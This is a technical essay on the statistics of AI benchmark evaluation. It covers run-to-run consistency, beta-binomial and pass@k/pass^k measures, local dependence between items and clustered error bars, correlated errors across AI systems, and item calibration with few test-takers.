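METR says on its dashboard that the truth is "somewhere in between" a model passing half the tasks every time and passing each task half the time. Its example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin flip, only 3% of the tasks would have had the same result in all six runs, and fewer still in eight. GPT-5 was much closer to all-or-nothing than to coin flips, although the tasks with mixed results are too many to ignore.

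"Every time" here means in every one of a handful of runs. An AI system with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass six out of six runs about 53% of the time, so some of the tasks in the first third are probably not certain successes.

Nguyen and Fithian checked the same thing across METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Using the success rate that the fitted curve gives for each pair of AI system and task, they calculated that all the runs of a pair would agree about 60% of the time if the runs were independent. That is far above 3% because most tasks are much easier or much harder than a given system's 50% point, and even independent runs nearly always agree when each has a 99% chance of success. In the data, all the runs agreed for 83% of pairs, so results were mixed for 17% of pairs instead of 40%, less than half as many as independence predicts.

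Part of the reason is that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty. Systems also have different strengths, so one may be able to use the software library that a task requires while an equally able one cannot. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve can still give the correct average success rate at each human time even if runs are not independent. But that average can't be taken as the chance of success on a particular task.

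### A shared hidden success rate

The usual statistical remedy is the beta-binomial model. It gives each pair of AI system and task its own hidden success rate, p, and draws that rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The runs are then independent passes and fails with chance p. They look correlated to anyone who does not know p, because a pass in the first run is evidence that p is high. Two numbers describe the distribution: the average success rate μ and the correlation ρ between two runs of the same task. The number of passes in n runs has the variance

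nμ(1 − μ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Without the last factor, this is the variance for independent runs with success rate μ. The last factor measures the overdispersion. At ρ = 0 it equals 1, and every task is the same coin flip. At ρ = 1 each hidden rate is either 0 or 1, which is the all-or-nothing case. For an average success rate of 50% and eight runs, the model gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Passed at least once | Passed every time | Mixed results |
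|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.5 | 80.4% | 19.6% | 60.7% |
| 0.7 | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A correlation of about 0.7 between runs roughly reproduces GPT-5's split into thirds. At that value, GPT-5 would have an 85% chance of passing a task again after passing it once, and a 15% chance after failing it once.

This 0.7 combines differences in difficulty between tasks of similar human time with GPT-5's own strengths and weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate statistical model separates the two. It estimates one difficulty for each task, shared by all AI systems, and then lets the hidden success rate of each pair of system and task vary around the value that ability and difficulty predict. Their ρ measures only this variation, so one would expect it to be smaller than 0.7.

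Correlated runs contain less information than the same number of independent runs. With ρ = 0.7, eight runs on one task give about as much information about the average success rate as 1.4 runs on separate tasks, and no number of repeats would raise that above 1.43. Nguyen and Fithian's fit therefore gives less weight to pairs with many runs. METR's error bars account for the correlation because its bootstrap resamples whole tasks. Treating 1,000 runs as independent would make the intervals much too narrow.

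Other benchmarks show the same pattern. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek added one overdispersion parameter to Rasch's model, which markedly improved its fit to both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. The ranking of AI systems hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995 between the versions, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. An analyst using those methods could therefore get the order about right and still be too confident that one system is better than the one ranked just below it.

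*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, compares four such models by how well they predict held-out results. Both beta-binomial versions, which allow for correlated runs, scored more than 100 points higher in log predictive density than their binomial counterparts. For Rasch's model, the gap was 155 points with a standard error of 21. Giving each item its own slope, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed to do on safety benchmarks, made no detectable difference.

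### Two ways to count repeated success

Two standard measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. Researchers introduced the first in 2021 for programs that write code, and the second in 2024 for customer-service agents. Both are averages over the tasks in a benchmark:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

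With k = 1, both equal the average success rate. With k = 2, the algebra shows what else they depend on. If V is the variance of the hidden success rates between tasks, then

pass@2 = 2μ − μ² − V

pass^2 = μ² + V

When the average success rate is 50%, the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds (pass@2) is 75% minus V, and the chance that both succeed (pass^2) is 25% plus V. V is the variance of the success rate across tasks, and it can be anything from 0 to 25%. Greater variation between tasks therefore raises the chance of repeated success and lowers the benefit of a second try. For larger k, pass@k and pass^k depend on more than the mean and variance of the distribution. If only the 50% average is known, pass^8 can be anywhere from 0.4% to 50%, and pass@8 anywhere from 50% to 99.6%.

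The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on how people use the AI system. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test every attempt and keep the first that works, and someone who retries in search of a dangerous result. Pass^k suits a company that wants the same refund procedure to work for every customer.

Both measures can be estimated without bias if there are at least k runs per task. If an AI system passes four of five runs on a task, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate gives 64%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. The error from the shortcut can become serious when k is much larger than the number of runs.

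Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested whether a fitted beta distribution, or a mixture of several, can estimate pass^k, the probability that k runs all succeed, when k exceeds the number of runs available. They had 80 runs per task for 104 combinations of AI system and benchmark, all in mathematics and science. They estimated pass^60 from only ten of the runs and compared the result with the figure from all 80. Raising the observed success rates to the power 60 gave an average error of 12 percentage points, compared with five for the fitted distribution. When k was no larger than the number of runs, direct counting was more accurate. The method's estimates were also uncertain on small benchmarks. With 30 competition problems and five runs each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

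### How consistent AI systems are

Whether an AI system is closer to coin flips or to all-or-nothing depends on the system and the tasks. The clearest comparison comes from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They wrote 507 office and customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and had 18 AI systems attempt each one 20 times in conversation with a simulated user. A run passes only if it leaves the company's records exactly as they should be. The table shows how many of the 507 tasks five of the systems passed in all 20 runs, in none, or in some:

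| AI system | Average success | All 20 runs | No run | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 | 415 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average pass rate. Astra passed 231 tasks every time, more than three times as many as Kimi-K3, but it also failed 147 tasks every time, while Kimi-K3 failed only 31 tasks in all 20 tries. On this evidence, Kimi-K3 is the better choice for someone who can check the results and retry, and Astra is better for someone who needs the same task to work every time. Even Kimi-K3's chance of success varies from task to task, since a system with a 57% chance on every task would almost never pass any of them 20 times in a row.

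These counts probably make the systems look somewhat less consistent than they are. The simulated user phrases its replies differently in each run, so the AI system does not face exactly the same conversation 20 times. Li and colleagues also count technical errors, such as a failed connection, as failures, so a single error turns a perfect record into a mixed one.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bug reports and feature requests. Devstral-2, an open coding system, solved 63.5% of the tasks in an average run. Over five tries, it solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. If it had had the same 63.5% chance on every task, those two figures would have been 99.4% and 10.3%. DeepSWE-preview, a weaker system, averaged 34.4%, with 52.9% solved at least once and 15.5% every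 time, so fewer than half of its successes in a typical run were on tasks it solved in all five tries.

When agents operate a computer through its screen, results across repeated runs of the same task range from mixed to almost all-or-nothing. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 passed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On the 50 tasks of *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra at its low-effort setting passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, for an average pass rate of 87%. If every task had the same 87% chance of success on every run, Astra would have passed only about 25 tasks all five times.

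Consistency across runs is itself hard to measure. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), half of the 24 tasks that were passed at least once in five runs were also failed at least once. On the same 50 tasks, the share with varying scores ranged from 18% for one AI system to 46% for another. But an earlier round of tests with the second system, in the same configuration, found varying scores on only 25% of a larger set that included those 50 tasks.

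It is unclear whether newer AI systems are becoming much more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 systems released from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. They measured consistency by doubling the success rate on each task, subtracting 1 and squaring the result. A task that always ends the same way scores 1, and one with equal numbers of passes and fails would score 0. Consistency was low across the systems and had improved little, and smaller systems were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger systems vary more because they can approach a task in more ways. However, a system that fails every run also scores 1, and with only five runs per task, a system with a 50% chance of passing each run would score 0.2 on average rather than 0.

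### Why the same task ends differently

One likely cause of variation between runs is that AI systems usually pick each next piece of text with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0, a system should always pick the most probable continuation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still varied, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change the choice when continuations are almost equally probable. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. Lowering the temperature can also reduce performance. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0.

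Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed the effect of request grouping. The share of tasks passed in all three runs rose for two of three small systems, from 12.5% to 18% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, and fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. For all three systems, this share was still below the average pass rate, so randomness in word choice did not fully explain why results varied between runs.

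Unclear instructions were another cause. A request may have several reasonable interpretations when the scoring program accepts only one, so an AI system whose interpretation varies between runs will get mixed results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the scoring program would check. The agent built on GPT-5 then passed 57.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 45.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.2% to 67.3%, and Kimi 2.5 only from 35.7% to 38.2%. Some of the apparent unreliability of AI systems therefore comes from the task description. Users may still get inconsistent results, because their own requests are seldom as precise as the rewritten ones.

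### What repetition leaves unchanged

Repeated runs normally use the same prompt, scaffold and starting files. A perfect record shows that the result is stable under those conditions, but a small change in them may cause failures. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the computer's screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in all three runs dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%. The GPT-5 agent's drop from 45.4% to 41.6% could have been chance, and Kimi 2.5 was unaffected. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, many systems' success rates fell, although the same systems handled simulated technical faults well.

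Changing the scaffold can change a model's score far more than repeating the run does. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of 500 tasks with a minimal scaffold, but 34.9% of the same tasks with a more elaborate one. Within either scaffold, the average of a full run typically varied by only one or two percentage points, so ten repeats with one scaffold would not have revealed the gap of almost 29 points.

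An AI system can also fail a task on every run while doing the work correctly, if the task itself contains an error. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of their benchmarks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Some of the third of tasks that GPT-5 never passed could in principle contain errors too, and more runs would not show whether they do.

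Evaluators can also vary the conditions deliberately and analyse the results with the same statistics. Tironi and colleagues treated each wording of a prompt as a task with its own hidden success rate, and fitted a beta distribution to the rates. From 300 results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they estimated how scores vary across wordings with an average error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for an item response method using the same data. Their method covers only the kinds of change that evaluators think to include, and it treats the questions as unrelated. Neither rewording prompts nor repeating single tasks can show whether an AI system's failures on different tasks tend to occur together.

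## Correlated errors across tasks

Suppose five tasks in a benchmark all require the same software library. Of two AI systems with equal overall ability, one can use the library and passes all five tasks, while the other cannot and fails all five. An item response model with a single ability parameter gives both systems the same chance of success on each task and treats the five results as independent evidence, when they are closer to one piece of evidence about whether a system can use the library. Such shared errors make benchmark scores look more precise than they are. They also change the chance that a whole set of related tasks will succeed, even if the average success rate stays the same.

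### How tasks come to share errors

Many benchmarks contain groups of similar items by design. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, so a system that can't solve a problem in German will probably fail it in French too. DROP, a reading test, has an average of 16 questions about each passage, and a system that misreads a passage may get most of them wrong. Some coding tasks also share a template and differ only in their data or names.

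Items with nothing obvious in common can also share errors. If the web browser in a scaffold is broken, the AI system fails every task that needs the web. If a system writes its answers in a format that the scoring program can't read, it loses points throughout the test. Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, produces shared successes instead, because a system that has memorised part of a benchmark passes more of those items than its ability predicts.

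Correlation alone does not violate local independence. Strong systems pass most items and weak ones fail most, so results on almost any two items correlate across AI systems. The assumption fails only if the correlation remains among systems of the same ability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, show how a trait that the statistical model omits can cause this. They give each attempt a continuous score, and the system passes if the score exceeds a threshold. In simplified form:

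score = (part predicted from ability and difficulty) + wz + noise

Here z is the omitted trait, such as how well a system keeps to a required format, and w is how strongly the item depends on it. The residuals left after subtracting the fit's predictions should be unrelated across items, but omitting z gives the residuals on two items a covariance equal to the product of the two weights and the variance of z. If both weights are 0.5 and both z and the noise have a variance of 1, the covariance is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

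The correlation is negative if the trait helps on one item and hurts on the other. Hardy and colleagues found a possible example in two benchmarks, IFEval and MuSR. IFEval tests whether a system follows precise instructions, and MuSR tests reasoning about long stories. Systems with a chat template, a sign of training to follow instructions, scored much higher on the ability specific to IFEval and lower on the one specific to MuSR. The MuSR estimate varied considerably with the sample of items, so it is only suggestive.

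### Yen's Q3

In 1984, the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed a direct check for local dependence, which she called Q3. For every test-taker and item, the analyst subtracts the fitted chance of success from the result, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If the fitted chance is 70%, a pass leaves +0.3 and a fail leaves −0.7. Q3 for items 1 and 2 is the correlation between these remainders across all test-takers:

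Q3 = correlation of (y₁ − P₁) and (y₂ − P₂)

If every AI system had a 50% chance of success on each of two items and the items were independent, a system would get the same result on both 50% of the time. With a Q3 of 0.2, that would rise to 60%. Analysts often subtract the average Q3 of all pairs from each pair's Q3 and treat results above 0.20 or 0.30 as signs of dependence.

The average Q3 is a weak indicator of dependence between items, and the share of pairs with high values is more informative. The fitting program estimates ability from the same results, so when a system passes more items than expected, its estimated ability rises until the positive and negative residuals roughly balance. This pushes the average Q3 towards zero whether or not some items depend on one another.

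### Two studies that seem to disagree

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calculated Q3 for five older benchmarks from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. They had the answers of about 3,500 to 4,700 AI systems on each, and fitted the three-parameter model to each benchmark separately. The last two columns give the share of pairs whose adjusted Q3 exceeded each threshold:

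| Benchmark | Items | Average Q3 | Above 0.20 | Above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Li, Tang and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and that shared templates or overlapping topics probably explain the exceptions.

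Hardy and colleagues, however, found that some pairs of items remained related under all six statistical models they tried. They used a later edition of the same leaderboard, with six harder benchmarks and more than 4,000 AI systems, and fitted each model to 400 small random samples of items from all six benchmarks. The simplest model had a single general ability. The one they preferred, the bifactor model, adds a separate ability for each benchmark. For every pair of items, they estimated how much the fit would improve if the parts of the two items' results that the model left unexplained could correlate.

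They also shuffled the items among the benchmarks at random and fitted the models again. On a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect, the bifactor model fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. Grouping items by benchmark therefore explains only part of the correlation between them.

The choice of data could explain some of the difference between the studies. Li, Tang and colleagues removed items that more than 95% of systems passed and items that barely correlated with the total score. This filtering seems unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because it does not target near-duplicates, which usually correlate well with the total.

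Whether the benchmarks are fitted separately or together probably matters more. If an analyst fits each benchmark separately, anything that affects the whole benchmark, such as its answer format, becomes part of the estimated ability and does not show up in the Q3 residual correlations. Fitting six benchmarks together makes these effects visible. But this cannot be the full explanation either, because the items remained related even under the bifactor model, which gives each benchmark its own ability.

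The two methods also define a violation differently. With about 3,000 AI systems in a sample, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so a test for any correlation can detect one of 0.05, far below the 0.20 threshold. The scales also differ, since a correlation of 0.2 between the continuous scores in Hardy and colleagues' model becomes about 0.13 at most between passes and fails. Both studies can therefore be right if strong dependence is limited to a small share of pairs and weak dependence is widespread. Applying both tests to the same answers would show how much each difference contributes.

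### What a family of items is worth

A small share of dependent pairs can still be costly. Take a benchmark of n items in families of m, where every result has variance σ² and any two results in the same family have correlation ρ. The sum of one family's results has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so its variance is

mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

There are n/m such families, and they are independent of one another. Adding up their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

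(σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for independent items. The second, called the design effect in survey research, has the same form as the factor for repeated runs of one task, with items in a family replacing runs.

With 200 items in families of five and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The benchmark therefore carries as much information about the average success rate as 200/2.2, or about 91, independent items. If the AI system passes half of the items, the usual 95% margin of error is 6.9 percentage points, but the correct one is 10.3. Adding more items to the same 40 families would help only a little, because even an unlimited number would carry no more information than 40/0.3, or about 133, independent items.

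In this example, only 400 of the 19,900 pairs (2%) belong to the same family, about the same share as exceeded 0.20 on TruthfulQA. The average correlation over all pairs would be only 0.006. Q3 values can therefore be near zero on average and high for only 1 or 2% of pairs even when more than half the information is lost. Such values do not prove that loss, because the dependent pairs on TruthfulQA may be more weakly correlated or arranged differently.

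The design effect also provides a check on METR's task weights. METR counts a family of m tasks as √m tasks, which is right if the design effect is also √m. That requires a correlation of 1/(1 + √m), which is 0.2 for a family of 16 tasks and 0.33 for a family of four. The square root therefore suits moderately related tasks, but it gives too much weight to near-copies and too little to tasks that share only a topic.

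### Error bars that allow for families

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for data that come in groups. They need no assumption about ρ. The analyst takes the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × sum of (s₁ − s̄)(s₂ − s̄)

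Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores on two questions from one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The products are mostly positive if an AI system tends to do either well or badly on all of a passage's questions, which increases the standard error, but they cancel out if the scores within groups are unrelated.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied this to the company's own AI systems on three benchmarks. Standard errors are in points on a 100-point scale, and the last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two errors:

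| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,890 |

The clustered standard error on DROP is three times the ordinary one, while on RACE-H, another reading test, it is only 10% larger. This is partly because DROP has 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three. But questions within a group also seem to be more strongly correlated on some benchmarks than on others. If each benchmark's groups were the same size, the design effect would imply a correlation of about 0.5 on DROP, 0.3 on MGSM and 0.1 on RACE-H. A single correction for all benchmarks would therefore be badly wrong for some of them.

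These large corrections are consistent with low values of Q3. Suppose that one passage is hard for all AI systems. In an item response fit, the passage's questions all get high difficulties, so the fit predicts the failures and no correlation remains for Q3 to detect. A single system's scores are still clustered, because a different choice of passages would have given it a different average. Clustered standard errors show how much the average depends on which groups of questions are in the test, whereas Q3 tests whether items depend on one another once their difficulties are known.

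METR's bootstrap, which resamples whole task families, serves the same purpose. Both methods require the analyst to know which items belong together. If a scaffold fault affects a quarter of the tasks across many families, neither method widens the error bars enough. A fault that affects all the tasks lowers every result without making the results vary more, so no calculation based on their variation can detect it.

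Whether families matter depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards agency's guidance document AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is how well an AI system does on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. For generalized accuracy, the questions are a sample, and a sample of 40 families gives less information about the population than a sample of 200 unrelated questions. Two AI systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

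For generalized accuracy, NIST recommends considering mixed models, which estimate an effect for each question together with the spread of those effects. An analyst can add an effect for each family:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability + family effect + question effect

The family effects follow a bell-shaped distribution, and its width shows how strongly results within a family tend to rise and fall together. Nguyen and Fithian include such effects in their statistical model of METR's data. NIST tested 22 AI systems on three benchmarks and found that mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, though the mixed models often had narrower intervals. These intervals depend on extra assumptions, and a mixed model that leaves out real families can understate uncertainty as much as a simple average does.

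Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A group of AI systems averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Their results on the penguin questions varied less from run to run but more from question to question, so they came closer to getting each penguin question always right or always wrong.

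*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) extends this approach to several levels, such as questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within domains. It is a statistical package from the UK AI Security Institute that fits Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior assumptions and give a range of plausible values for each estimate. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The package estimated its success rate at 47% on coding (95% interval 44 to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (95% interval 83 to 85%).

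Luettgau and colleagues conclude that conventional error bars are too narrow, but their example doesn't show this for the separate domains. They compare their 95% intervals with bars of one standard error on either side of the average, which are about half as wide as a 95% interval. The conventional 95% interval for coding runs from 44 to 50%, almost the same as theirs. Their statistical model also doesn't account for RACE-H, one of the reasoning benchmarks, having several questions per passage.

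A simple average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, and its conventional margin of error is less than one percentage point. HiBayES instead puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at about two-thirds, with an interval that covers both. The eight thousand questions measure these two domains precisely, but they provide little more evidence about how the system would do in a third domain than two observations would.

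### Adaptive tests and dependent items

Adaptive tests depend more heavily on local independence, because the estimated precision determines when the test ends. Li, Tang and colleagues built an adaptive test, ATLAS, that picks each item at random from the five most informative items left. It stops when the standard error, calculated from the total information, falls below a set limit. If two items are near-copies, ATLAS counts their information twice and may stop too early. Near-copies also predict each other well, so the fitting program can give them steep slopes. Since information grows with the square of the slope, an adaptive test may then select these items more often.

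With a standard error limit of 0.1, ATLAS used an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items. If errors follow a bell curve, a standard error of 0.1 means an average error of about 0.08. ATLAS's ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.064 on TruthfulQA, but by 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.157 on HellaSwag, about twice the error that the stopping rule implied.

Dependence between items explains at most part of the error, since TruthfulQA had the largest share of item pairs with high Q3 but the smallest error. ATLAS also uses a different formula for ability during the test than for the full set, which could account for some of the gap. Even with errors of this size, 41 items give a rough ranking with little computation.

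Dependence between items can also make a test look more reliable than it is. When Li, Tang and colleagues split GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into random halves, the rankings by ability correlated at 0.993. But a random split puts similar items in both halves, so it can't show whether the ranking depends on the kinds of problem in the set. Between GSM8K and the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU, the correlation was only 0.738, though this was still well above the 0.504 for rankings by percentage correct.

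### When several tasks must all succeed

Shared errors affect the chance that an AI system completes every task in a linked set. Suppose a project has ten tasks and the system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the errors are fully shared, all ten succeed or fail together, and the chance is 90%.

Someone who multiplies the success rates is therefore too pessimistic about finishing the whole project if the errors are shared. The same person is too optimistic about the risk of a large failure. With independent errors, five or more of the ten tasks fail only about 0.2% of the time, and with fully shared errors they fail 10% of the time. The beta-binomial model from the analysis of repeated runs gives the cases in between, with ρ now as the correlation between tasks:

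| Correlation ρ | All ten succeed | Five or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

Every row has an average of one failure, so the average success rate doesn't show which row applies. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a large failure about 15 times as likely as it is with independent errors. Miller's results on MGSM imply a correlation of about 0.3, but that is for translations of the same problem. Errors on ten invoices in the same layout may be about as correlated, while errors on ten unrelated office tasks should be much less correlated.

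A high correlation between errors helps when a product needs every part to work, but it harms an organisation that can handle failures one at a time and not many at once. For example, a company that can correct one wrong payment in ten by hand may be unable to correct all ten on the same day.

Benchmarks probably underestimate some of this correlation. Evaluators usually run all the tasks with one working scaffold and exclude or repeat runs in which the equipment fails. In ordinary use, a changed website or a faulty software update can stop every job that depends on it. Benchmark tasks also start from fresh, correct files, whereas tasks in a real project often use the output of earlier ones. An undetected error in one task may then cause the AI system to fail the next, even if it would have passed that task with correct inputs. Neither Q3 nor a clustered standard error measures how errors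 spread from one task to another.

### Errors that different AI systems share

Errors can be correlated across different AI systems as well as across one system's tasks. Different systems can make the same mistake on the same task, so a system used to check another may miss its errors.

Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are retrained, merged or compressed variants of a small number of base systems. The submitter's identity explained about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for architecture. Treating related entries as independent makes estimates of item difficulty look too precise. If 4,000 entries came in groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would provide only about as much information as 315 independent entries.

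*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 AI systems. On one leaderboard, when two systems both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random from four-option questions, they would have agreed a third of the time. Errors were more similar between systems with the same developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate systems had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

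More recent results support this. Li, Tang and colleagues estimated the item parameters of ARC, a science test, from 3,296 AI systems, leaving out every system in the Mixtral family. They used these parameters in adaptive tests of the 321 Mixtral systems. The average error in ability was 0.091, hardly more than the 0.084 for a random selection of systems, so the items that were hard for other systems must have been mostly hard for Mixtral systems too. The error was 0.126 for systems released after the ones used to estimate the parameters, so difficulty seems to change more with time than between these families.

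Shared difficulty can make comparisons between AI systems more precise. If two systems answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences. When both scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated gap, because hard questions lower both scores and this shared effect cancels in the difference.

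The same similarity makes AI systems less useful for checking each other's answers. Suppose that two systems each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and that someone accepts an answer only when both agree. If the errors are independent, both systems are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so only 0.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, both systems are wrong on 5.5% of questions. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as on the leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, 3.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. The second system still removes more than half of the errors, but the error rate is about nine times what it would be if the errors were independent.

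A checker that grades another system's work may behave differently from one that answers the question afresh. Finding a mistake can be easier than avoiding it, especially if the checker can run the code. But in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges favour systems whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase. Using a checker from another developer is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two error rates as if they were independent.

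Correlated errors also affect the evidence about benchmarks themselves. Land and Bikel's check of suspected labelling errors relied on the verdicts of several strong AI systems. If those systems share a misconception, their agreement can make a correct answer key look wrong. Several similar systems therefore add less to such a check than the same number of independent ones would.

People may be better at catching some of these errors because they find different things difficult. NIST estimated how difficult the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, were for 22 AI systems, and found only a weak relationship with the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. This evidence is only suggestive because, as NIST notes, the writers' ratings may not be accurate for people either. Tests that run a program, or compare a calculated value with a measured one, have a clearer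 advantage because any mistakes they contain need not come from the same training data as the AI system's.

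## Simulations and calibration studies: when the estimates can be trusted

NIST estimated the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond questions from the results of 22 AI systems, which psychometricians would consider a very small sample for a human exam. A 2018 simulation study, *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods*, compared samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 test-takers and found that difficulty estimates were noticeably less precise with 500 than with the larger samples. AI benchmarks often have only a few dozen test-takers but thousands of items. Simulations can show how much this matters because researchers set the true abilities and difficulties and can compare the estimates with them.

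### Few test-takers and thousands of items

Adding items to a benchmark makes the ability estimates more precise but does little for the difficulty estimates, since each item's curve depends on the AI systems that attempted that item. The standard error of a difficulty follows from the same information formula as that of an ability, with the total taken over test-takers instead of items. The table gives it for items with a slope of 1, when abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

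| Test-takers | Item of average difficulty (b = 0) | Hard item (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

With 12 AI systems, the 95% interval for an average item's 50% point extends about 1.2 in each direction, a range that contains more than three-quarters of the abilities. Steeper items would have smaller errors, but the table assumes that the slope and all the abilities are known, and a real fit has to estimate those too.

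The abilities of AI systems also tend to form clusters, for example when a benchmark's makers test several leading systems and a few small, old ones. Suppose that six systems have an ability of −2 and six have an ability of 2, and that an item has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Each weak system has a 12% chance of passing the item and each strong one has an 88% chance. There is a 22% chance that all the strong systems pass and all the weak ones fail. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, which fits equally well anywhere between −2 and 2. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that the slope estimate does not converge in such cases, because a steeper curve always fits better. With 30 systems split the same way, the chance of this is about 2%. Fitting programs usually prevent infinite slopes with fixed limits or prior assumptions, but these then largely determine the published slope.

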